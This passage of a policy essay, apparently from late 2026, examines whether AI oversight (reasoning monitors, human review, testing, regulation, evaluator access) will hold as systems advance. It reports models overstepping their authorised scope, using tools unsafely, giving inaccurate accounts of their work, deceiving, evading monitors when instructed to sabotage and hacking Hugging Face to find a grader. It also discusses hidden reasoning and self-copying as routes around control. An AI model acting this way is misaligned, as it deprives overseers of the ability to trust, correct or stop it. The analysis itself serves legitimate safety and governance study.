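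By September 2026 he was writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", and he gave several causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training pressure reaches text they had meant to shield from it. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Better pre-training makes them smarter even when they write nothing down. This last change follows from making models more capable, so it can happen without anyone making a mistake.

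The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which describes monitorability as "significantly lower" than in GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information and sometimes got past internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and infers from this that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is reassuring for now, because a plan that takes a long chain of thought would still have to be written out in readable text. But a stronger model can do more without writing anything, so more tasks need little reasoning with each generation.

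OpenAI therefore wants ways to audit a model that don't depend on its written reasoning. Pachocki hopes to scale up monitoring of a network's internal activity. This could replace some of the lost evidence, but researchers can still explain only fragments of that activity.

### Reviewers who cannot keep up

Human approval depends on the person understanding the proposed action and paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents undermine both. The person supervising an agent is usually also its user, so she has to judge each step and foresee its consequences while pursuing her own task. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than she can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that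 an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed the tests.

Practice doesn't necessarily fix this. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators practise less as machines do more, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can become training data, so the next model would learn from poor judgements.

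Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older forms of automation, early studies and users' own reports. It proposes remedies, including deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers and practice that preserves skills. So it doesn't show that human oversight of agents is impossible, but it does support Manheim and Homewood's warning that approval can become a formality.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* by comparing costs. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to verify widens, and companies gain by deploying unchecked work. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because people become experts through the routine work that agents take over first. The model is theoretical,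 so it is better evidence that there is pressure to deploy unchecked work than of how strong that pressure is.

Anthropic already feels some of this pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the company's bottleneck, an example of Amdahl's law. If review took a share $h$ of the original working time, and AI makes everything else $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

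$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}.$$

With $h = 20\%$, the factor never exceeds five, however fast the AI becomes. To go faster than that, a company has to spend less time on review.

A developer can instead let AI do the reviewing. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 of the billion actions Anthropic analysed. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

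This is probably a sensible use of scarce attention, but it makes human oversight depend on how well AI monitors rank the cases. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking one another may share blind spots. Two monitors that each miss 5% of bad actions would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same actions.

### When the tested system keeps learning

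Greater capability weakens these controls gradually, but a change of method could remove some of them all at once. Continual learning is the clearest example. Today customers use the same fixed weights that the developer tested, and each update is another fixed model that the developer can also test. If a system's weights kept changing as it learned from its work, customers would be using weights that the developer had not tested.

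The more the system could change in a day, the sooner its test results would be out of date. Suppose that each day of learning carries a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous ability or habit that the original tests would have caught. The chance of at least one such change is about 3% after a month and 31% after a year. Many customers would also want their own copies, each learning separately about that customer's business. With 1,000 copies and the same odds, the developer should expect about one dangerous change a day. Copies doing similar work would tend to learn similar things, so the changes would come in clusters. Even so, no developer could put every copy through the several weeks of testing that Astra received.

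As partial remedies, a developer could retest samples of the copies, restrict what they may learn, or keep new knowledge in a separate store that people can inspect and erase. It could also return a misbehaving copy to its last tested state, but that would delete what the customer had paid for it to learn, so the developer would have a commercial reason to hesitate.

Catalini and colleagues expect continual learning to spread and treat alignment as ongoing maintenance. In their model, a given amount of human oversight can keep a system behaving as intended only while the gap between what the system can do and what people can check stays small enough. Today's deployment frameworks treat safety more like a test that a model passes before release, with monitoring afterwards. If a system kept learning after release, its safety would depend mostly on that monitoring.

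### Reasoning outside language

A change in network design could remove written reasoning much faster than growing capability does. OpenAI has already made a limited version of this change. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. An ordinary reasoning model passes text through its layers, writes the next piece of its reasoning, and then takes that text as input. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it writes anything. Each pass does some of the reasoning in strings of numbers that people can't read.

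Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He may be right about Astra, but outsiders can't separate the effect of the loops from the other causes he lists until OpenAI publishes more about the design.

Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent it sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of advanced AI, said that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and he asked for an industry standard. Companies have incentives to go further. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy.

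Developers could still monitor what such a system did and search its internal activity for warning signs, but they would lose much of their evidence about why it acted. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face attack. Without that reasoning, they would have known about the break-in but had few clues that the agents were looking for a grader.

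DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm is broad enough to include looped transformers, so premise 2 could be true even if one of the main controls of 2026 were no longer available.

### Capability bought at run time

Some rules use the amount of computation in a model's training to estimate how dangerous it might be. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Such rules assume that capability comes mainly from training. Since OpenAI's o1, developers have also made models more capable by letting them reason for longer or make more attempts while in use. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift toward this method would undermine rules based on training-compute thresholds.

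Repeated attempts show why. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and a computer can check the answer. If the attempts are independent, then in 300 of them it finds a solution with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The result of a capability test applies only to the budget that the testers allowed. By paying for more attempts at each task, a customer may get a more capable system than the testers measured, without any further training. Extra attempts help much less where nobody can easily check the answers.

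A company that hosts a model can also monitor run-time computation. It can see which users consume a lot, cap their use, or ask what the work is for. Ord pointed out that if the first human-level systems are expensive to run, few copies will operate at first, and stolen or published weights will be less useful to people without many chips. Rules that now apply to training could therefore apply to use instead, but someone would have to rewrite them.

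The same difficulty arises if better software replaces hardware as the main source of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that most proposals for governing AI focus on hardware, for instance by tracking who holds how much of it. It argues that even without a sudden jump, safeguards could quickly become inadequate if ordinary software improvements fed back into further improvements.

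### A method that small groups can afford

If anyone builds Byrnes's brain-like system, development would no longer be limited to a small number of developers, which today's controls also depend on. When only a few companies can train the strongest models, governments know which ones to inspect and testers know which ones to ask.

The monitors and sandboxes might still work for any developer who used them, but the argument's conclusion covers every developer. Suppose each has a 99% chance of keeping its system under oversight, independently of the others. The chance that all of them succeed is about 95% with five developers and less than 1% with 500. If the system also ran on cheap hardware, there would be no hosted service to shut down.

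Society would then depend more on defences that work without controlling the dangerous system. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for AI that can secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time, though he says this must not excuse recklessness. Such defences might prevent a catastrophe, but they would not put the attacker's system under oversight.

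### Which controls survive which changes

The table below shows how a developer that tried to keep using today's controls would probably fare. The last column assumes only that the system is cheap to build and run.

| Control | Property it relies on | More capable, same methods | Continual learning | Reasoning not in language | Capability bought at run time | Low-compute method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
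| Tests before release | The system in use behaves like the one tested | Weakened | Lost | Weakened | Weakened | Kept |
| Trained refusals and values | Training covered situations like those in use | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Weakened, since retraining is cheap |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Hard thinking happens in honest, readable text | Weakened | Kept | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Monitoring of actions | A monitor can recognise harm in time | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Kept |
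| Human approval | The reviewer understands and keeps up | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened | Kept |
| Isolation | The system can't find a gap its builders missed | Weakened | Weakened | Kept | Weakened | Kept |
| Hosting and withdrawal | The developer holds the only usable copy | Weakened | Kept | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Rules based on training compute | Capability requires a large training run | Kept | Weakened | Kept | Weakened | Lost |

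Except under a low-compute method, more capable or differently built systems would weaken the controls that let people see what a system is doing more than those that let people stop it. A company can switch off its servers without understanding the model that runs on them. But it has to know when to do so, and by then a system that is good enough at breaking into computers may have copied itself elsewhere. So, at least for systems that a few large firms host, Premise 3a is more likely to fail because nobody notices a reason to intervene than because intervention has become impossible.

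### When AI runs the research

AI systems that do AI research would change the pipeline itself, and might bring in any of the other changes faster than people could adapt. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI does large pieces under close direction) or higher. None had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do, test a solution and deploy it on its own.

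Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The index may undercount work that leaves few records. It also measures who does the work but not how much the work matters. A few people may choose the next large training run in an afternoon, and that choice can matter more than months of debugging, so leading 26% of the work does not mean producing 26% of the progress.

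METR tried to measure the progress directly, with access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that figure very uncertain.

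The estimate has several weaknesses. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

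However, there is evidence that people still direct AI research. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said that the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers, and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in November that METR had found AI still unable to make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

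But the estimates have been moving quickly. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that September's system card for Opus 5.5 already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Substantial acceleration is a danger even before full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this, and METR's November findings bear out the criticism.

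In section 24 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people could oversee fast, AI-driven improvement without slowing it down, because they can monitor research without performing its steps. Basic research could proceed with little human guidance, but applications would need a good deal of it to do what users want.

This answers the claim that automated research makes oversight impossible. A company can let agents run experiments all night and still require people to approve a release, a larger computing budget or access to a new network. Anthropic's monitors already work roughly this way. The reply is weaker where it distinguishes research from applications, because the agents that do research in 2026 are themselves general systems and can do harm before release, as they did in July.

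Faster research also makes each outside review harder. If research goes twice as fast, a 27-day review like Astra's spans as much progress as 54 days did before. At ten times the speed, it spans about nine months' worth, and the reviewers may be examining a system the company has already replaced internally. They could review more often, but that needs more people or more trust in AI reviewers. They could also demand longer pauses, but that gives up some of the speed automation was meant to provide.

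Outsiders could track whether oversight keeps up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for this, and for whether automation speeds up safety work as much as capabilities work. Anthropic has reported that in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. According to the website Globaia, METR had planned to examine the split between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached any conclusions.

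## Will developers and governments keep release under oversight?

A control protects people only while the company that owns it keeps using it. Premise 3b is that the people who hold the controls over advanced systems will keep using them, even if they lose money or a lead over a rival by doing so. Whether they do depends more on incentives and laws than on engineering. Companies and governments had to make several such choices in 2026, which provide some evidence about these incentives and laws.

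### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that ordinary pressures will keep AI under control. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society over decades, through institutions that people already know how to run. The word doesn't imply that AI is minor, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

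Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the difference with programming. The language model is the invention, and a code editor that uses it is the innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals make simple apps with the editor, and continues as people adapt to what it makes possible. Each has its own speed, and benchmark scores measure only invention.

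Narayanan and Kapoor think that in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption lags decades behind what is technically possible. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool sold by the hospital software company Epic, which looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Failures like this make buyers cautious. A hospital or bank wants proof of reliability before it gives a system important work, its regulator may require that proof, and the courts can make it pay for accidents. A developer that keeps its systems under control should therefore win customers from one that doesn't.

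Self-driving taxis fit this pattern. Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after a serious accident and a dispute with regulators. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, stayed in business.

Unlike Pinker's appeal to a culture of safety, this argument doesn't require developers to be conscientious. It also addresses the fear that a misaligned system will seize power, on the grounds that nobody would give a system much power until it had proved reliable in less important work. That reply is weaker for systems that can tell when they are being tested, because they might behave reliably only until they had power.

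### Agents in 2026

OpenAI released Astra much faster than a reader of the essay might expect. In *GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September, OpenAI announced access for a limited set of organisations and promised it over the following days to all paying ChatGPT subscribers, and to programmers through OpenAI and Amazon. The announcement suggests letting the model update customer records and fill in tax forms. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the consumer release was to come with restrictions.

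Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a system can be available without being widely adopted. Someone who lets an agent complete a tax form and then reads it over gives up little control, and even millions of people doing this wouldn't mean that AI was running hospitals. This reply is fair, and the release of Astra doesn't refute their thesis about high-stakes fields.

The July breach is a bigger problem for their argument. The research model that broke into Hugging Face did damage although no bank or hospital had adopted it. The checks they expect to slow AI's spread are mostly in customers' hands, and few exist inside a developer's own laboratory, where AI spreads quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had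 reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gain. But they do show that researchers took up a new system within months, without waiting for the proof a hospital would want.

*ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

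### Liability and competition

Liability also has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose that another month of testing would reduce the probability of a disaster by $\Delta p$. If the disaster would cost society $H$, the company is worth $V$, and the month's delay would cost it $L$ in lost business, then liability gives it a reason to wait only if

$$\Delta p \cdot \min(H, V) > L.$$

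Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the month's delay reduced the risk of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the company would avoid an expected loss of at most $1.25 billion. Society would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion if the disaster cost $10 trillion. If the delay cost $5 billion, the company would release the model even though society would prefer it to wait. For accidents that a company can afford to pay for, the harm $H$ is smaller than the company's value $V$, and the company's interests match society's. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from liability is therefore strong for ordinary harms but weak for the catastrophic ones that advanced systems might cause.

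Competition makes $L$ larger. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the race has pressured even companies that praise caution, such as Anthropic and DeepMind, into hurrying. The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, compete closely. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rivalry affected the launch date, but a developer that delays a release risks losing customers when a rival offers savings like that.

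An agreement to wait together would reduce this disadvantage, since no developer would gain on the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among his supporters, and President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among his opponents. METR found that, over the same period, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before. That is consistent with Amodei's call for coordination, but it also shows how little a company slows down while it waits for the others.

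### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic has changed its written commitments more than once. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. By then its policy had broad capability thresholds for level 4 but lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in the main list of revisions.

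The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A serious argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But it means that the company expects to pause only when doing so would do little harm to its competitive position. If several companies adopted the same rule and none had a significant lead, none would have to pause.

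Even when a rule stays the same, its effect depends on who decides whether it applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer can follow its policy and still postpone the consequences by interpreting ambiguous evidence in its own favour.

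The absence of a written pledge has not predicted conduct very well either. Months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it stopped its hacking evaluations and some of its training because of the summer's incidents. Companies have also kept some promises more fully over time. In 2023 the leading companies agreed to let the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) test models before release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, while it was unclear whether OpenAI had. In 2026 the institute tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published unflattering results.

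### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for premise 3b. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but in late September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that it had not met the company's standard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor.

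The problems seem to have come with an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI calls laziness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had advertised progress on keeping models within scope. On a test it built after the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A developer can evidently lose such a gain from one version to the next, so a good result for one model doesn't justify skipping the test for its successor.

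No law forced OpenAI to cancel the launch, and it was competing hard at the time. But the cancellation was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, OpenAI kept the underlying model for further work, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the news of the cancellation. The faults were also commercial problems, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a company to behave this way.

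A dangerous model that did exactly what customers asked would be a harder test, and GPT-6.2 Astra comes closer to being one. InfoCity reports that it was OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. Its framework requires safeguards at that level but not a halt, so the release followed the rules. The release therefore provides little evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a well-behaved, profitable model because of what it could do.

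### What became of the embedded evaluators

Outsiders could judge release decisions better if they could see the evidence behind them. On 12 September, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

By December Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator. The six METR employees who started in October have office space and company hardware. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR may publicly challenge any redactions that Anthropic requires. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

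Independence is a separate problem, since Anthropic chooses its evaluators. The first it named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said evaluators must be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

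Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, saying that the study was separate from the September pledge and that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, some of the information the public needs to check the company is dangerous to publish, which is a good reason to give evaluators deep access. His argument also suits a company that would rather keep its methods secret.

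OpenAI has done less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes the agreements as worthwhile but well short of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to review the company's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The evaluators can't access the company's internal chat, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

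The agreements followed a dispute over contact with outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much from talking with staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

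### Which rules bind, and when

A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, so premise 3b is stronger where the law requires oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence creates no regulation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. In September they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Trump has praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

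The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to the oversight defined in the argument's conclusion, except that a government holds them instead of the developer. However, they are only months old, and because they apply mainly to models on the European market, they barely cover research and testing before release.

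The same summer, the EU also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, which include hiring and medical devices. These duties now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to slow adoption in such fields, but in this case the EU delayed the rules before they could do so.

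In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, but only while they remain in its framework, which it can rewrite if it publishes the new version and gives reasons. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause. New York's RAISE Act adds its own reporting duties, and Illinois has a bill on the subject, SB 315.

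OpenAI also has obligations under the agreements that let it restructure as a business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the state attorneys general obtained commitments covering how OpenAI tests and supervises unreleased models and how quickly it resumes work after a failure. On this reading, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must answer for its handling of the Hugging Face breach.

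| Rule | Does it bind? | Stage it mainly reaches | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes; fines and orders to withdraw | Release and afterwards | Commission able to enforce since 2 August |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes; fines | Release, with reports on internal use | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes; fines | Release, with incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
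| OpenAI's commitments to attorneys general | Yes, on OpenAI only | Development, testing and release | In force; campaigners are examining compliance |
| White House accord | No | Internal monitoring and outside evaluation | Signed on 29 September |
| Developers' own frameworks | Only where a law such as California's applies | All stages | Developers can rewrite them |

Binding rules are weakest at the stages where the harm of 2026 occurred. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. But the argument from present practice is about release, and Europe's legal position on release is better than it was a year earlier. In America, a developer that released a dangerous system would mostly have to explain its decision afterwards.

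### Open-weight models

None of these rules can restore control over a model once its developer has published the weights. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but copies on other people's computers would keep working. Users can also remove the safeguards cheaply. Doing so for Meta's Llama 2 costs about $200 in server fees, according to the commentary in AI Frontiers. Theft of the weights would have much the same result as publishing them. According to the same commentary, Mark Zuckerberg said in early 2024 that Meta would build AGI and open-source it, and representatives of the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a similar intention a year later.

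Open models trail the best closed models by four months on average (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). If that average held for Astra, which came out in September 2026, somebody would publish an equally capable open model around January 2027. OpenAI's restrictions on advanced hacking would then be useful but temporary, giving defenders about four months to repair their software.

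A model can match a rival on general tests and still be much better or worse at a particular dangerous skill, so the average lag may not hold for each skill. The average also compares open models only with closed models that the public can use, and companies hold stronger ones internally. Anthropic had finished training one by July that was still unreleased in November, so open models trail the true frontier by more than four months. If research at the leading companies is now twice as fast as before, a four-month lag also represents twice as much progress.

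Developers' past publications also don't establish what they will publish in future. A company might give away a good chatbot to attract programmers but withhold a system that can break into operating systems, either because it fears the consequences or because its government forbids publication. If an advanced system needs a data centre to run, most people who downloaded it couldn't afford to use it, though this limit weakens as computing gets cheaper.

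Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capable models will spread, and they think attempts to prevent this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences, as email filters stop fraudulent messages whatever software wrote them. They are optimistic that society will cope with AI, which it might do even if many models had no overseer. That optimism gives much less support to the claim that every advanced system will be under oversight when its developer releases it. A single open-weight release of an advanced system would make that claim false, even if the first such system was released under careful control.

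### A project run by the state

A government might also take over the development of advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) works out how such a programme could be overseen, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable.

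Her proposal keeps many of today's practices but changes who can enforce them. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever they increased computing by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Staff could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need a safety case before each new stage. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could refuse permission to train a new model or give a system more access, and no American company is subject to such a board today.

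Her model for urgent warnings is the CRITIC system, which the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could have helped OpenAI in June and July 2026, when warnings about its agents reached people who didn't understand them or didn't stop the work.

A state project would worry about competition from other states, though not about customers switching to a cheaper rival. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to keep the option of giving up the race if it can't build AGI safely. The people in charge would find this hard, because the state would probably have started the project to beat an adversary. They would also have little reason to publish results or admit outside evaluators. Such a project might keep its systems under very tight control and never release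 them. The argument from present practice would then not apply, and citizens would depend on the state to oversee itself.

### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, set out to release no product before superintelligence in order to shield itself from commercial pressure. This plan removes a motive to release too early, but also the pressures that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, because a company without customers has nobody to demand reliability or sue over accidents. Its first release would also be its most important, and the company would have no earlier releases to learn from.

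Sutskever has since moved towards the usual practice. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He still considered going straight to superintelligence possible, but expected that even then the release would be gradual.

Meanwhile, the companies that do sell products have moved a little in his original direction by keeping their strongest models for their own research. If a model is worth more for doing research than as a product, its developer has a commercial reason not to release it at all. Customers and market regulators would then have little influence over the most capable systems, and employees and any evaluators inside the company would have to notice if something was wrong.

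## How did earlier forecasts of how AI would be built and controlled turn out?

People have been predicting how developers would build and handle advanced AI for well over a decade. Some based their predictions on the software of their day, much as forecasters now do with Astra. No advanced system exists yet to test these predictions, but AI has changed enough since 2012 to show which expectations were going wrong.

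### Tools that would only advise

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the clearest early forecast from existing practice. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warned that an advanced AI would pursue its own goals. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had assumed such a system would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user.

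On his account, tools and agents begin with the same calculation. Given some data $D$, the program looks for the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(a; D)$$

that scores highest on a chosen measure $P$. An agent then carries out $a^*$. A tool displays it, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, and a person decides what to do. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. Practically all software up to then could run as a tool, and it usually did, so he concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

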